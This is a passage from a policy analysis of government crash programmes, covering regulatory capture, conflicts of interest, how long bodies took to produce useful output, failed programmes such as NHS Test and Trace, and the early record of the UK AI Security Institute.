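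Losing a sponsor also harmed the two services to different degrees. GDS lost much of its authority after 2015 but kept its funding and most of its work, partly because millions of people used GOV.UK every week and no minister could simply shut it down. The US Digital Service mostly improved systems that belonged to other agencies. If it stopped work, those agencies would still have their websites, so the public might not notice for some time that the people who knew how to fix them had gone.

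A government that needs a technical team quickly could start one under a minister's authority, then ask the legislature for a permanent legal basis once the team has produced something useful. For GDS, the obvious time was after the launch of GOV.UK, when Maude still had more than two years left in office. The US Digital Service had a similar chance after the repair of HealthCare.gov, although a divided Congress might well have refused.

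## Relying on the regulated industry for expertise

The engineers who came from Google to repair HealthCare.gov had no reason to defend the site because they had not built it. In a new or very specialised field, a government may not find experts with that independence, because almost everyone who understands the technology works for the firms the government must buy from or oversee. In 2020, for example, most experts in vaccine manufacturing worked for drug companies. The AI institutes have a similar problem because they depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

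Governments draw on industry knowledge in three main ways. They can hire people from companies or take them on secondment, in which case they stay on the company's payroll and later return to it. They can set up advisory boards whose members keep their outside jobs. Or they can delegate work to a company, whose own employees then carry out checks that officials would otherwise do.

Relying on an industry for expertise can lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of this in 1971. If a rule costs 100 million customers one dollar each and gives five firms $20 million each, the firms will lobby hard for it, while few customers will notice it. Capture can also happen without bribery, because officials who get all their facts from an industry may adopt its view of what is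 possible.

The risk depends on how the government gets expertise from industry. Staff hired from industry may favour an old employer or hope to return to it. Industry advisers can steer a decision without being responsible for the result, and may learn the government's plans before their competitors do. When officials delegate work to companies, they may never see the evidence, so they cannot tell what they are missing.

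It is hard to measure how much such connections affect spending. Ağca and Igan, in *The Lion's Share*, studied an unexpected surge in US defence spending and found that firms that lobbied received about a third more in contracts than firms that did not. They found a similar pattern for firms with political connections on their boards. But their data could not show that lobbying or connections caused the difference, and firms that are good at winning contracts may also be more likely to lobby.

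### Executives at a dollar a year

US law generally bars agencies from accepting unpaid work, so many executives who joined the government during the Second World War took a salary of one dollar a year while their companies kept paying them. They worked at the Office of Production Management, which coordinated arms production, and then at the War Production Board, which replaced it in January 1942.

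A Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, had been investigating defence contracts since March 1941. Its report of 15 January 1942 criticised these executives at length. *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (Glotzer 1942) reprinted the main passages in a Trotskyist magazine. The committee said that the executives, who represented the largest companies and had to approve all important contracts, naturally thought that only companies like their own could do the work and that there was no time to consider smaller ones. It said they also thought that producers of strategic materials should not have to expand if this might hurt their postwar profits, and that manufacturers should not have to convert factories that were making money from civilian goods.

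The committee mostly blamed habit rather than dishonesty. It wrote that the executives "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions" they had formed as managers. It also found that copper, lead and zinc producers had held back extra output to get higher prices, and that the three largest car makers had earned $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, compared with $296 million in 1939. These findings show why companies might want to delay, but not that the executives in Washington helped them.

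The committee recommended that the government pay the executives properly and that the executives cut ties with their companies. Howe (1942) replied in *What the Truman Report Revealed And What Should Be Done About It* that this would change little, quoting the committee's remark that such men expected to work for the same class of employers afterwards. Howe was writing for a socialist newspaper and wanted a workers' government, but the objection applies to any temporary recruit from industry.

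Donald Nelson, who had run the War Production Board for two weeks, answered the committee on 28 January. He said he could not organise war production without the executives, because the government needed their knowledge of business. According to Glotzer, he did not think they would give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000. He also complained that the committee was frightening away businessmen he badly needed, according to a press caption kept by the Truman Library (1942).

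Nelson did accept some limits. According to an administrative history of the war on ibiblio, no executive could make a decision involving his own company, and the head of each industry branch had to come from outside that industry. Nelson also let the Army and Navy keep the power to award contracts, because he thought executives with this power would face so much criticism that he could not recruit the people he wanted.

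These rules left many branches with a head who knew little about the industry or the people in it. The board could still consult industry through its advisory committees, which eventually numbered more than 750. Their members paid their own expenses, received no confidential information and came from businesses of all sizes. Paid staff of trade associations could not join. Oil and railways were exceptions, since the government relied on the organised industries themselves to run them.

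Complaints about delay continued despite the rules. Robert Guthrie, a businessman at the board, resigned on 14 March 1942 over how slowly industries such as refrigerators, radios and carpets were converting to war work. Time's *U.S. At War* summarises his charge that the dollar-a-year men were generally holding the effort back. It also quotes the London *Economist*'s similar comment about British businessmen in government, that a man from the trade would "see the pain more clearly than the necessity".

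The board's Planning Committee in effect agreed with Guthrie on the main policy questions. It was a small group under the economist Robert Nathan and had no administrative duties. The board then issued a large number of orders limiting civilian production, and many of the "business as usual" executives left. On 21 April Nelson said that conversion would be complete by the end of May. In June the Senate committee concluded that the executives' attachment to their own industries had delayed war production, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

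The board's speed after Guthrie resigned suggests that at least some of the earlier delay was avoidable. But the executives did not cause all the problems of 1942. In six months the military and other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the whole economy had produced in its best year. Some conversions were also mistakes. Locomotive factories began making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, so an executive who urged caution was not necessarily protecting his company.

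It is also unclear whether the executives sent contracts to their own firms. *The arsenal of democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2018) found that a state's industrial capacity in 1939 strongly predicted how much contract spending it received, and that electoral politics mattered much less. This is some evidence against political favouritism, but comparing states cannot show whether officials favoured particular companies within a state. Large companies also had much of the capacity, so a fair process and a biased one could have produced similar results.

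### Moncef Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was the US programme to develop, pay for and distribute COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. On 15 May 2020 President Trump introduced Moncef Slaoui as its chief scientist, who would lead it with General Gustave Perna. Slaoui had worked at GSK for 29 years and was on Moderna's board. Both companies were developing vaccines that the programme might buy.

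Federal officials must disclose their finances and sell any holdings related to their work. Slaoui said he would not take the job on those terms, ProPublica reports, so the administration treated him as a contractor and paid him $1. Contractors do not have to follow the same ethics rules, but they are not supposed to have as much authority as employees.

The terms he accepted differed from one interest to another.

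| Slaoui's interest | What he agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Seat on Moderna's board | Resign |
| Moderna stock options, worth about $12 million | Sell, and give any gain since the evening of 14 May to cancer research |
| GSK shares, worth about $10 million | Keep, but give the National Institutes of Health any gain above the average of a drug-company share index |
| Seat on the board of Lonza, which helped to make Moderna's vaccine | Resign, before receiving any shares |

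The promise about Moderna let Slaoui keep whatever his options had gained before 14 May. KFF Health News reports that on 16 April the company received about half a billion dollars from the federal government, and its share price jumped. Thirteen days later, Moderna gave Slaoui options on 18,270 shares, in addition to the 137,168 he already had.

The GSK clause, which WSHU (2020) describes, removed only part of Slaoui's conflict of interest. If his $10 million of shares rose by 20 percent while the index rose by 12 percent, he would have to donate $800,000. If GSK did worse than the index, he bore the loss himself, so he still had a financial reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the company. The clause also covered only his time at Operation Warp Speed, although a contract signed in 2020 could affect GSK's shares for years.

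Slaoui told the *New York Times* that he was keeping the shares because "this is my retirement" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2020). Critics also objected that he was still a partner in Medicxi, an investment firm with stakes in several companies working on vaccines and treatments.

Campaign groups complained to the health department's inspector general and the federal ethics office. Public Citizen's *Vaccine Czar Should Be Subject to Conflict of Interest Code* explains that they wanted the government to classify Slaoui as a special government employee, a category for temporary staff who must follow conflict-of-interest rules. Craig Holman of Public Citizen told GPB, a public broadcaster, that Slaoui's contract barely described his work and gave him "a lot of wiggle room". A government contracts lawyer thought such a short description was not very unusual. The objection to Slaoui's status was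 stronger, because he jointly led a national programme and so had more authority than an ordinary contractor.

In the summer of 2020, the programme agreed a $2.1 billion deal for the vaccine that GSK was developing with Sanofi. AlterNet's *Trump's vaccine chief picks his own former employer for $2.1 billion deal* (2020) presents this as Slaoui's choice. The award looks bad, especially since the vaccine arrived late, but it is weak evidence of favouritism because the British Vaccine Taskforce chose the same vaccine. That comparison is imperfect, since some of the senior British experts had also worked for GSK or its predecessors. When so many experts are connected to the same few companies, it is difficult to find an independent opinion to check a decision against.

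### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe before airlines can fly it. Congress requires the agency to run a programme, called Organization Designation Authorization, that delegates some of this work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

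This arrangement lets the regulator use engineers who know the aircraft well, and without it the regulator would need many more staff. It was the FAA's normal way of working when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, and was not adopted as a short-term response to an emergency.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). These were the conclusions of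 the committee's Democratic majority (Shepardson, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, 2020).

Business Jet Traveler reports that the committee found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the delegation and several cases in which authorized representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but not with the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The committee also criticised Boeing for withholding test results on how slowly a pilot might react to a fault. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to share the results, but the committee called its failure to do so "inexcusable".

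Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and FAA engineers might have made some of the same technical mistakes. The 2016 case is the clearest evidence against the arrangement, because a person acting for the regulator knew about a concern that the regulator was unaware of. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, told ABC News that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe". A regulator that mainly checks compliance with existing rules may not notice when a new design makes those rules inadequate. To notice that, it needs its own engineers who understand the design.

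### How well the safeguards work

None of these cases includes a controlled comparison, so the evidence for each safeguard comes from what happened after a government used it or left it out.

Disclosure requires people or companies to reveal their interests, which lets journalists and legislators ask questions. Sometimes this alone changes behaviour. In early 1942 a House committee was preparing a report on naval contracts, some of which had produced enormous profits. Glotzer cites two newspaper columnists who found that companies refunded $27 million after receiving the committee's questionnaire but before it published the report. Slaoui, too, agreed to sell his Moderna options within days of his appointment, amid public criticism. KFF Health News could trace when he received them only because Moderna had to file the information with the financial regulator. But disclosure does not stop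 anyone from taking part in a decision, and a count of conflicts, like the Vaccine Taskforce's, gives little indication of how serious they are.

Divestment, or selling the asset that causes the conflict, goes further. It works well for shares, since an official with no Moderna options cannot profit from them when the share price rises. It does not remove conflicts that come from friendships or hopes of a future job, and it may deter good candidates. Slaoui's refusal to sell his GSK shares is evidence of this problem, although candidates have an incentive to exaggerate how firmly they will refuse. In the same month, Kate Bingham agreed to stricter terms at the Vaccine Taskforce, including a ban on COVID-19 vaccine investments by her firm's funds. A government should therefore find out whether another qualified person would accept the normal rules before it makes an exception.

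Recusal keeps officials out of decisions that affect their own interests. Nelson's rules probably prevented the most obvious abuses, but Guthrie resigned while they were in force. An executive who never ruled on his own company could still sympathise with a whole industry that wanted to delay conversion. Recusal is also hard to apply in a field with few companies, because an official who cannot rule on GSK can still affect it by approving or rejecting a competitor.

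Rival suppliers reduce the damage that one biased adviser can do. A government that buys several vaccines does not depend on any single supplier's recommendation, and competitors have a reason to point out each other's weaknesses. The War Production Board could have made more use of competition. According to ibiblio's history, its contracts were too concentrated in large corporations, while many small manufacturers had spare capacity. Competition was little help with the 737 MAX because Airbus could not inspect Boeing's software. Rivals are therefore more useful to a buyer, who can compare offers, than to a regulator who has to judge one product.

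The evidence is strongest for having staff inside government who can check what companies tell them. Nathan's Planning Committee had no industry to defend, and it supported Guthrie's position just before the board sped up conversion. Government production can also provide a standard of comparison. Howe reports that the Senate committee found battleships from private shipyards cost $8 million to $10 million more than those from government yards. Without its own yards, the navy would have found it harder to tell that it was overpaying.

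Expert staff also need the power to reject poor work. The Senate Historical Office describes an Army Air Forces inspector who complained about rough bearings in engine parts made by Wright Aeronautical and was told that in wartime "we couldn't be too choosey". An army official later testified that three engines ready for shipping were taken apart and found to be unfit for any aircraft. The government had people who could recognise the defects, but some army officials regarded employees who reported them to Congress as insubordinate.

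### Would keeping industry out have cost more?

The best argument for borrowing experts from industry is that delay can do far more harm than a conflict of interest. The British Taskforce estimated that the pandemic cost about £20 billion a month. If vaccines recovered only a tenth of that, an expert who brought vaccination forward by a month would save about £2 billion, roughly the value of the whole American contract with GSK and Sanofi. This calculation leaves out the lives that earlier vaccination would save.

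The need for expertise is a good reason to hire people from industry but a weaker reason to exempt them from conflict-of-interest rules. Nobody knows how many dollar-a-year men would have accepted a government salary, because Nelson did not test it. Conflicts can also cause delay. In June 1942, the Senate committee complained mainly that executives recruited to speed up war production had slowed it down. If a biased vaccine expert had backed the wrong company, the mistake could have wasted months as well as money.

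Critics of borrowed expertise worry that the state will still depend on industry after the emergency ends. The War Production Board is a partial counterexample, because most of its work directing factories ended with the war and the government closed it in November 1945. Dependence is more dangerous when the task is permanent, as in aviation safety. A manufacturer's engineers learn more with every new aircraft, and officials who only read their reports fall further behind.

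Employing experts directly does not remove every conflict of interest, since the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. But its staff worked for the government, so when Congress split the agency, the new regulator could keep them. A government cannot keep Boeing's authorized representatives unless it persuades them to leave Boeing. If a government borrows experts for a task that will outlast the emergency, it should have permanent staff work beside them from the start and give those staff the authority to take over.

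## How long each body took, and what failed programmes show

The seven historical bodies took between 3 and 18 months from their founding to produce their first output that users or outside experts relied on. The median was about 8 months.

| Body | Founding | First specialists | First working output | First relied-on output | Months | Starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | August 2014 | August 2014 | November 2014: second HealthCare.gov enrolment | The same | 3 | A working site and some of the people who had repaired it |
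| National Defense Research Committee (radar) | June 1940 | November 1940 | January 1941: rooftop set | February 1941: Army request for sets | 7–8 | British magnetron, prewar radar research |
| Vaccine Taskforce | April 2020 | May–June 2020 | August 2020: first contract | December 2020: first vaccination | 8 | Vaccines already in development |
| Bletchley Park | August 1939 | September 1939 | Early 1940: army and air force Enigma | April 1940 at the earliest: reports to the War Office and Air Ministry | 8 or more | Polish solution, about 200 staff |
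| Atomic Energy Commission | January 1947, when it took control | Inherited | April 1947: explosive charges | April–May 1948: Sandstone tests | 15 | The Army's laboratories and plants, some in poor condition |
| NASA | October 1958 | Inherited | August 1959: Explorer 6 | April 1960: Tiros 1 | 18 | About 8,000 staff, laboratories, military rockets |
| Government Digital Service | Spring 2011 | Early 2011 | May 2011: prototype | October 2012: GOV.UK | 18 | Directgov and its staff |

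Some of these dates are debatable. Bletchley disguised its early reports, so it is hard to know how far commanders relied on them. The US Digital Service gets credit for an enrolment period without a serious failure, but HealthCare.gov had been working since the previous December. Harder results took longer than the first ones. Bletchley took 22 months to read German submarine messages, NASA took 31 to put an astronaut in space, and the Atomic Energy Commission took 33 to start a new reactor at Hanford.

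### Radar and vaccines, step by step

President Roosevelt created the research committee on 27 June 1940. According to *The World War II crisis innovation model*, its only staff at first were its eight members. The Radiation Laboratory's first scientists started work on 10 November and had a radar set running on the roof by early January. More than two-thirds of the six months between the committee's founding and the rooftop test passed before the laboratory had any staff. The committee also lacked the British magnetron until September. The laboratory took only about two months to get a set running, but the British had already made the hardest invention, the magnetron.

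The Vaccine Taskforce opened on 17 April 2020. Kate Bingham agreed to chair it on 6 May, and by her account its main specialists were in place six weeks later. The first contract, with AstraZeneca, followed in August, and vaccination began on 8 December, 235 days after the taskforce opened. The National Audit Office notes that developing a vaccine typically takes at least ten years and that the business department was aiming for 12 to 18 months.

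The Taskforce controlled only part of those 235 days, because companies had to develop and test the vaccines. The four months to the first contract are a better measure of how quickly the Taskforce learned to buy them.

### How much the starting stock explains

NASA inherited the most resources but tied for the slowest time, partly because launching a satellite takes longer than signing a contract. Comparing different bodies is therefore a poor way to judge how much inherited resources help. Comparing two tasks within one body is more useful, because both had much the same leaders and rules.

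OSRD had a working radar set within months of getting the magnetron, but its search for synthetic penicillin failed. The Vaccine Taskforce quickly bought an existing vaccine plant, while the new manufacturing centre it supported fell behind schedule. NASA drafted specifications for the Mercury capsule within three weeks, then spent two and a half years building and testing the system. In each case, someone had already done the groundwork for the quick part, though the tasks also differed in difficulty.

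Hallett, the chair of the Covid-19 Inquiry, makes a similar point about vaccines, which can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve. She credits networks such as the UK Vaccine Network and earlier work on vaccine technologies, including mRNA vaccines that scientists had often conceived as cancer treatments.

All three bodies that took about eight months had received the hardest part from someone else, so they give no reason to expect similar speed from a body that has to do the underlying science itself.

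### Why a list of successes misleads

People remember these bodies because they worked, and few officials propose a new version of one that failed. Even among the successes, people remember the most spectacular best. *The World War II crisis innovation model* observes that writers who want to repeat the wartime effort usually invoke the Manhattan Project, although it was only one of dozens of programmes that OSRD started.

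This is selection bias, and it can make a useless feature look important. If governments set up 100 emergency bodies, 80 of them with a head from outside government, and 20 percent succeed with or without an outside head, then 16 of the 20 successes will have one. Someone who studies only the successes will find an outside head in 80 percent of them and may recommend one, even though it made no difference. To find out whether a feature helps, a researcher must compare the success rates of bodies with and without it, which requires knowing about the failures.

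Failures can also be overlooked when a later effort succeeds. The US government's first uranium committee made slow progress, but Bush's organisation absorbed it and the Army later built the bomb, so the committee is usually described as the first stage of a successful project. The problems with British testing and contact tracing in 2020 are much more fully documented.

### NHS Test and Trace

On 5 May 2020, the day the government asked Bingham to chair the Vaccine Taskforce, Boris Johnson called Dido Harding and asked her to lead a taskforce on testing and tracing. Harding had run the telecoms company TalkTalk and chaired NHS Improvement, which oversaw hospitals. She told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that she understood the job as operational, which meant rapidly building a service for the whole population.

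NHS Test and Trace began on 28 May 2020 as part of the health department. It tested people for Covid-19, asked those who tested positive whom they had met, and told those contacts to isolate. The National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021) reports that the service spent £13.5 billion of its £22.2 billion budget in 2020–21, with 77 percent of the spending going to testing and 7 percent to tracing. The service signed 964 contracts worth £14.1 billion.

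In April 2021 the service had 2,239 consultants, who made up 45 percent of its central staff. It had planned in November 2020 to reduce their number, but the April figure was slightly higher than December's. It blamed skills shortages and low pay in the civil service, along with uncertainty about its coming merger into a new health agency. The Independent reported about 2,500 consultants in early February at an estimated £1,100 a day each, or £2.75 million a day in total.

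The auditors' figures for the service's performance are mixed.

| Measure | Target or standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Close contacts reached | At least 80 percent, from the government's scientific advisers | 84–94 percent each week from December 2020 to April 2021 |
| Time from booking a test to reaching contacts | 72 hours in 80 percent of cases, later 48 hours | Met the 72-hour target from January 2021 and the 48-hour target in March, for in-person laboratory tests only |
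| Share of paid time that contact-centre staff spent working | 50 percent on average | 11–49 percent |
| Share of new infections found | A key indicator | No figure after November 2020 |

Test and Trace met its 48-hour target about ten months after it opened, so it was not especially slow compared with the successful bodies. But it performed worst when infections were rising fastest. In December 2020 the share of in-person tests with results within 24 hours fell as low as 17 percent, then recovered to 90 percent by late April. The service also had no equivalent target for other laboratory tests, which made up 84 percent of the total in March and April 2021.

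Surveys suggested that only a minority of people with symptoms asked for a test. If one infected person in three took a test, and the service met its targets of reaching 90 percent of those who tested positive and 85 percent of their contacts, it would reach only about a quarter of all infected people's contacts (⅓ × 0.90 × 0.85). Some of these contacts would not isolate. Only 43 percent of people with symptoms said they fully complied with the isolation rules, and the service had no target for compliance.

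The service's own model estimated that testing, tracing and isolation together reduced the average number of people each infected person went on to infect by 18 to 33 percent in October 2020. Most of the effect came from people staying at home as soon as they had symptoms. The auditors pointed out that the model's baseline was a situation in which nobody isolated, so the estimate was too high if some people would have isolated anyway.

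In March 2021 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee was much harsher. Ministers had by then allocated £37 billion over two years, but according to PoliticsHome, the MPs found no evidence that the spending had made a difference to the pandemic, and said the service had not kept its central promise to prevent further lockdowns. Civil Service World's *MPs question return on DHSC’s ‘staggering’ £37bn NHS Test and Trace programme* reports that Harding replied, in a statement issued by the health department, that the service was essential and that 80 percent of its budget went on buying and carrying out tests.

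The Institute for Government's *Gaps in policy, not just operational failings, are the problem with Covid* argued that the government had a reasonable defence, at least on testing. It noted that the service had spent only £5.7 billion by the previous November, and that ministers had helped create unrealistic expectations of tracing. It agreed with the MPs about the consultants.

Ministers had justified the cost of NHS Test and Trace by saying it would prevent lockdowns, which was a harsh standard to judge it by. The service did increase its laboratory capacity to 800,000 tests a day by January 2021 and contributed to the UK's important work tracking new variants. The stronger criticism is that the government spent £13.5 billion on it in a year but could not show how many infections it prevented.

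The service also made poor use of what already existed. The Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* was published on 19 November 2026. According to the summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, it found that the UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but no coordinated laboratory capacity, so widespread community testing stopped by March. It also found that people asked to isolate received too little financial and practical help. Local public health teams knew their areas, and by spring 2021 nearly all local authorities were tracing people who were harder to reach, but they still could not get all the data they needed. *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), written for the directors of public health, asked for local data down to postcode level.

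### The uranium committee

Test and Trace had more money than it could spend, whereas the US uranium committee had almost none. After the discovery of nuclear fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei, in December 1938, scientists first asked the Army and Navy to pay for research, but neither did, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. On 19 October 1939 Roosevelt wrote to Albert Einstein that he had set up a committee of civilians and military officers to study uranium, according to the department's *Manhattan Project 2010*. Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it.

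The committee reported on 1 November that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that the committee recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard at Columbia University hoped that graphite would slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, and they needed to measure how many neutrons the graphite absorbed.

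The first grant, $6,000 from the Army and Navy, appears in a memorandum of 20 February 1940, sixteen weeks after the recommendation. The committee did not meet again until 28 April. That October, Bush's committee gave the new radar laboratory a starting budget of $455,000, about 76 times as much as the first grant.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014) says that the committee and other officials lacked a "sense of urgency". The museum's biography of Briggs adds that he was in poor health and struggled to get the money physicists needed. Starting with a small experiment made some sense, because its result would help show whether a large programme was worthwhile, but this does not explain why it took sixteen weeks to find $6,000.

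Bush's research committee took over the work in June 1940. The Department of Energy reports that he approved funding through the end of the year for research on the chain reaction and all four methods of separating uranium isotopes. He also barred foreign-born scientists from membership of the uranium committee for security reasons. This excluded Fermi, Szilard and Eugene Wigner, who had all attended its April meeting.

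Progress was still slow in 1941, although the same organisation had produced a working radar set in six months. More money and better management were evidently not enough when so much of the science was unknown.

### Which features separate success from failure

Explanations of why crash programmes succeed often include a measurable goal, an existing scientific base, a willing user and control over spending.

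| | Radar | Vaccine Taskforce | Test and Trace | Uranium committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Detect aircraft and ships | Doses of an approved vaccine | Tests and calls, but not infections prevented | Unclear: power, weapons or both |
| Scientific base | Strong | Strong | A reliable test, but less knowledge of how to get people to isolate | Weak |
| Willing user | Army | Most of the public | A minority of people with symptoms | Army and Navy unenthusiastic |
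| Control over spending | Access to the president's funds | Large budget and fast approval | Large budget and emergency purchasing | Very little money |

Control over spending is the least convincing explanation. A lack of money clearly held back the uranium committee, but Test and Trace was not effective even though it had plenty of money and could buy without competition. The scientific base explains the uranium committee's slow progress better than it explains the problems of Test and Trace.

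The clearest difference between the two successes and the two failures is that the successes had willing users. The Army asked for radar sets, and almost 87 percent of adults in England had received at least one vaccine dose by July 2021, according to Hallett. Test and Trace needed people to be willing to take a test and stay at home. Better sick pay might have persuaded more people to do so, so users' willingness depended partly on government policy.

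A clear goal also helped, provided that progress was measured by what the programme was meant to achieve. The Vaccine Taskforce could measure its progress in doses of vaccines that an independent regulator had approved. Test and Trace could count its phone calls, but it could not learn much from that count about how many infections it had prevented.

Four cases are far too few to establish any of this. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, that feature would appear in both successes and neither failure one time in 16. Someone who checked four unrelated features would have a 23 percent chance of finding at least one such match, and someone who checked ten would have a 48 percent chance. Anyone who knows that a programme failed may also be tempted to describe its goal as vague or its users as reluctant.

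Cause and effect may also run the other way, with a good product creating willing users. The Army asked for radar sets only after the laboratory had one working on a roof, and more people may have wanted the vaccines because trials had shown that they worked.

Governments also did not assign these features at random. They may give experienced leaders and generous funding to the tasks they think most likely to succeed, in which case the choice of task could explain the result. The Vaccine Taskforce and Test and Trace are the best comparison. They had the same prime minister, started within weeks of each other and faced the same virus, so none of these factors can explain why one did better. But Bingham knew the drug industry well, while Harding had no comparable background in testing or infectious disease. Buying from a few companies was also much easier than changing the behaviour of millions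 of people, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of expertise from that of the task.

Timing also makes the American programmes hard to compare. Roosevelt set up the uranium committee in October 1939 and Bush's committee in June 1940, as German armies were defeating France. Bush's committee may have moved faster than the uranium committee because it was better designed, or because officials were by then frightened enough to give Bush what he asked for.

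Luck also played a part, because experts had given each vaccine only a small chance of working. If all the leading vaccines had failed, the Taskforce might now be remembered mainly for the money it paid in advance, even with the same staff and contracts.

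## What the UK AI Security Institute copied and lacked

In April 2023 the British government tried to use the Vaccine Taskforce's methods again. It committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and on 18 June it named an outsider, Ian Hogarth, as chair. Hogarth had founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said the taskforce would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, but did not mention a delegated spending limit.

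At first the taskforce had to research the safety of advanced AI and help the country benefit from it by finding uses for AI in public services and building British expertise. Rishi Sunak's government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then made it a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took only the safety work and that the science department kept the rest.

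The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department in July 2026, he moved the institute to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The institute has kept going under Conservative and Labour governments, whereas ministers decided to close the Vaccine Taskforce about two years after it opened.

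### How long it took

| Step | What had happened | Months after April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First researchers | Researchers were in post by 2 November 2023 | No more than 7 |
| First model tests | The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 | No more than 19 |
| First published evaluations | The institute had released dozens of its tests by November 2024 | No more than 19 |
| First relied-on output | Other governments and AI companies were using its software by November 2024 | No more than 19 |
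| Clearest case of a minister acting on its advice | Burnham cited its warning on 30 November 2026 | 43 |

Most of these figures are upper limits. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce had spent four months building its team by November 2023. The institute's first task was to set up a process for testing new models before their release, so regular testing probably began after that. *Our First Year*, written a year later by the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, gives the total of 16 models but no date for the first test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had worked with the institute on tests of their most advanced models.

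The earliest good evidence that outsiders relied on the institute is AI companies' use of Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. These companies employ many programmers and could have written their own, so their choice of Inspect is stronger evidence than praise. A time to competence of up to 19 months would make the institute about as slow as NASA and the Government Digital Service, which each took 18. The figure is 17 months if counted from Hogarth's appointment.

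Inspect is a tool, however, and the institute's main job is to judge models. It would be more useful to know when the institute's findings first led a company to change a model or a minister to change a policy. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, but doesn't say when the first was found.

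The effect on a minister is easiest to see in the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* of 29 November 2026. The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed their uncertainty but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's statement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

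Prime Minister Andy Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement under Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The letter was only one reason for these steps. Burnham said he had also drawn on conversations with the heads of AI companies, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

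### What the institute has and does

The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That is less than £660,000 per technical employee, so much of the money probably goes on other staff, computing and grants. The institute can award more than £15 million to outside researchers and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million, nearly two years' budget at the current rate, though *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this covers.

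The AI Security Institute pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who nevertheless credit it with bringing top technical people into government. Bletchley Park also recruited people who could have earned more elsewhere, but many of them would otherwise have been conscripted. The institute's staff can leave for an AI company at any time.

The institute tests models in several ways because no single test is sufficient. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to measure its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a threat such as cyber-attacks try to get dangerous help from the model. The institute also runs human uplift studies, which resemble clinical trials. If 30 of 100 novices complete a harmful task with the model's help and 20 of 100 complete it without, the model has raised the success rate by ten percentage points. These studies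 are slower than automated tests, but they measure whether a model helps the people who might misuse it.

Some of the AI Security Institute's research needs no special access to models. In 2026 it compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the pattern continues, a dangerous ability found in a closed model could be freely available about half a year later, which gives the government a rough idea of how long it has to prepare. The institute has also published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*.

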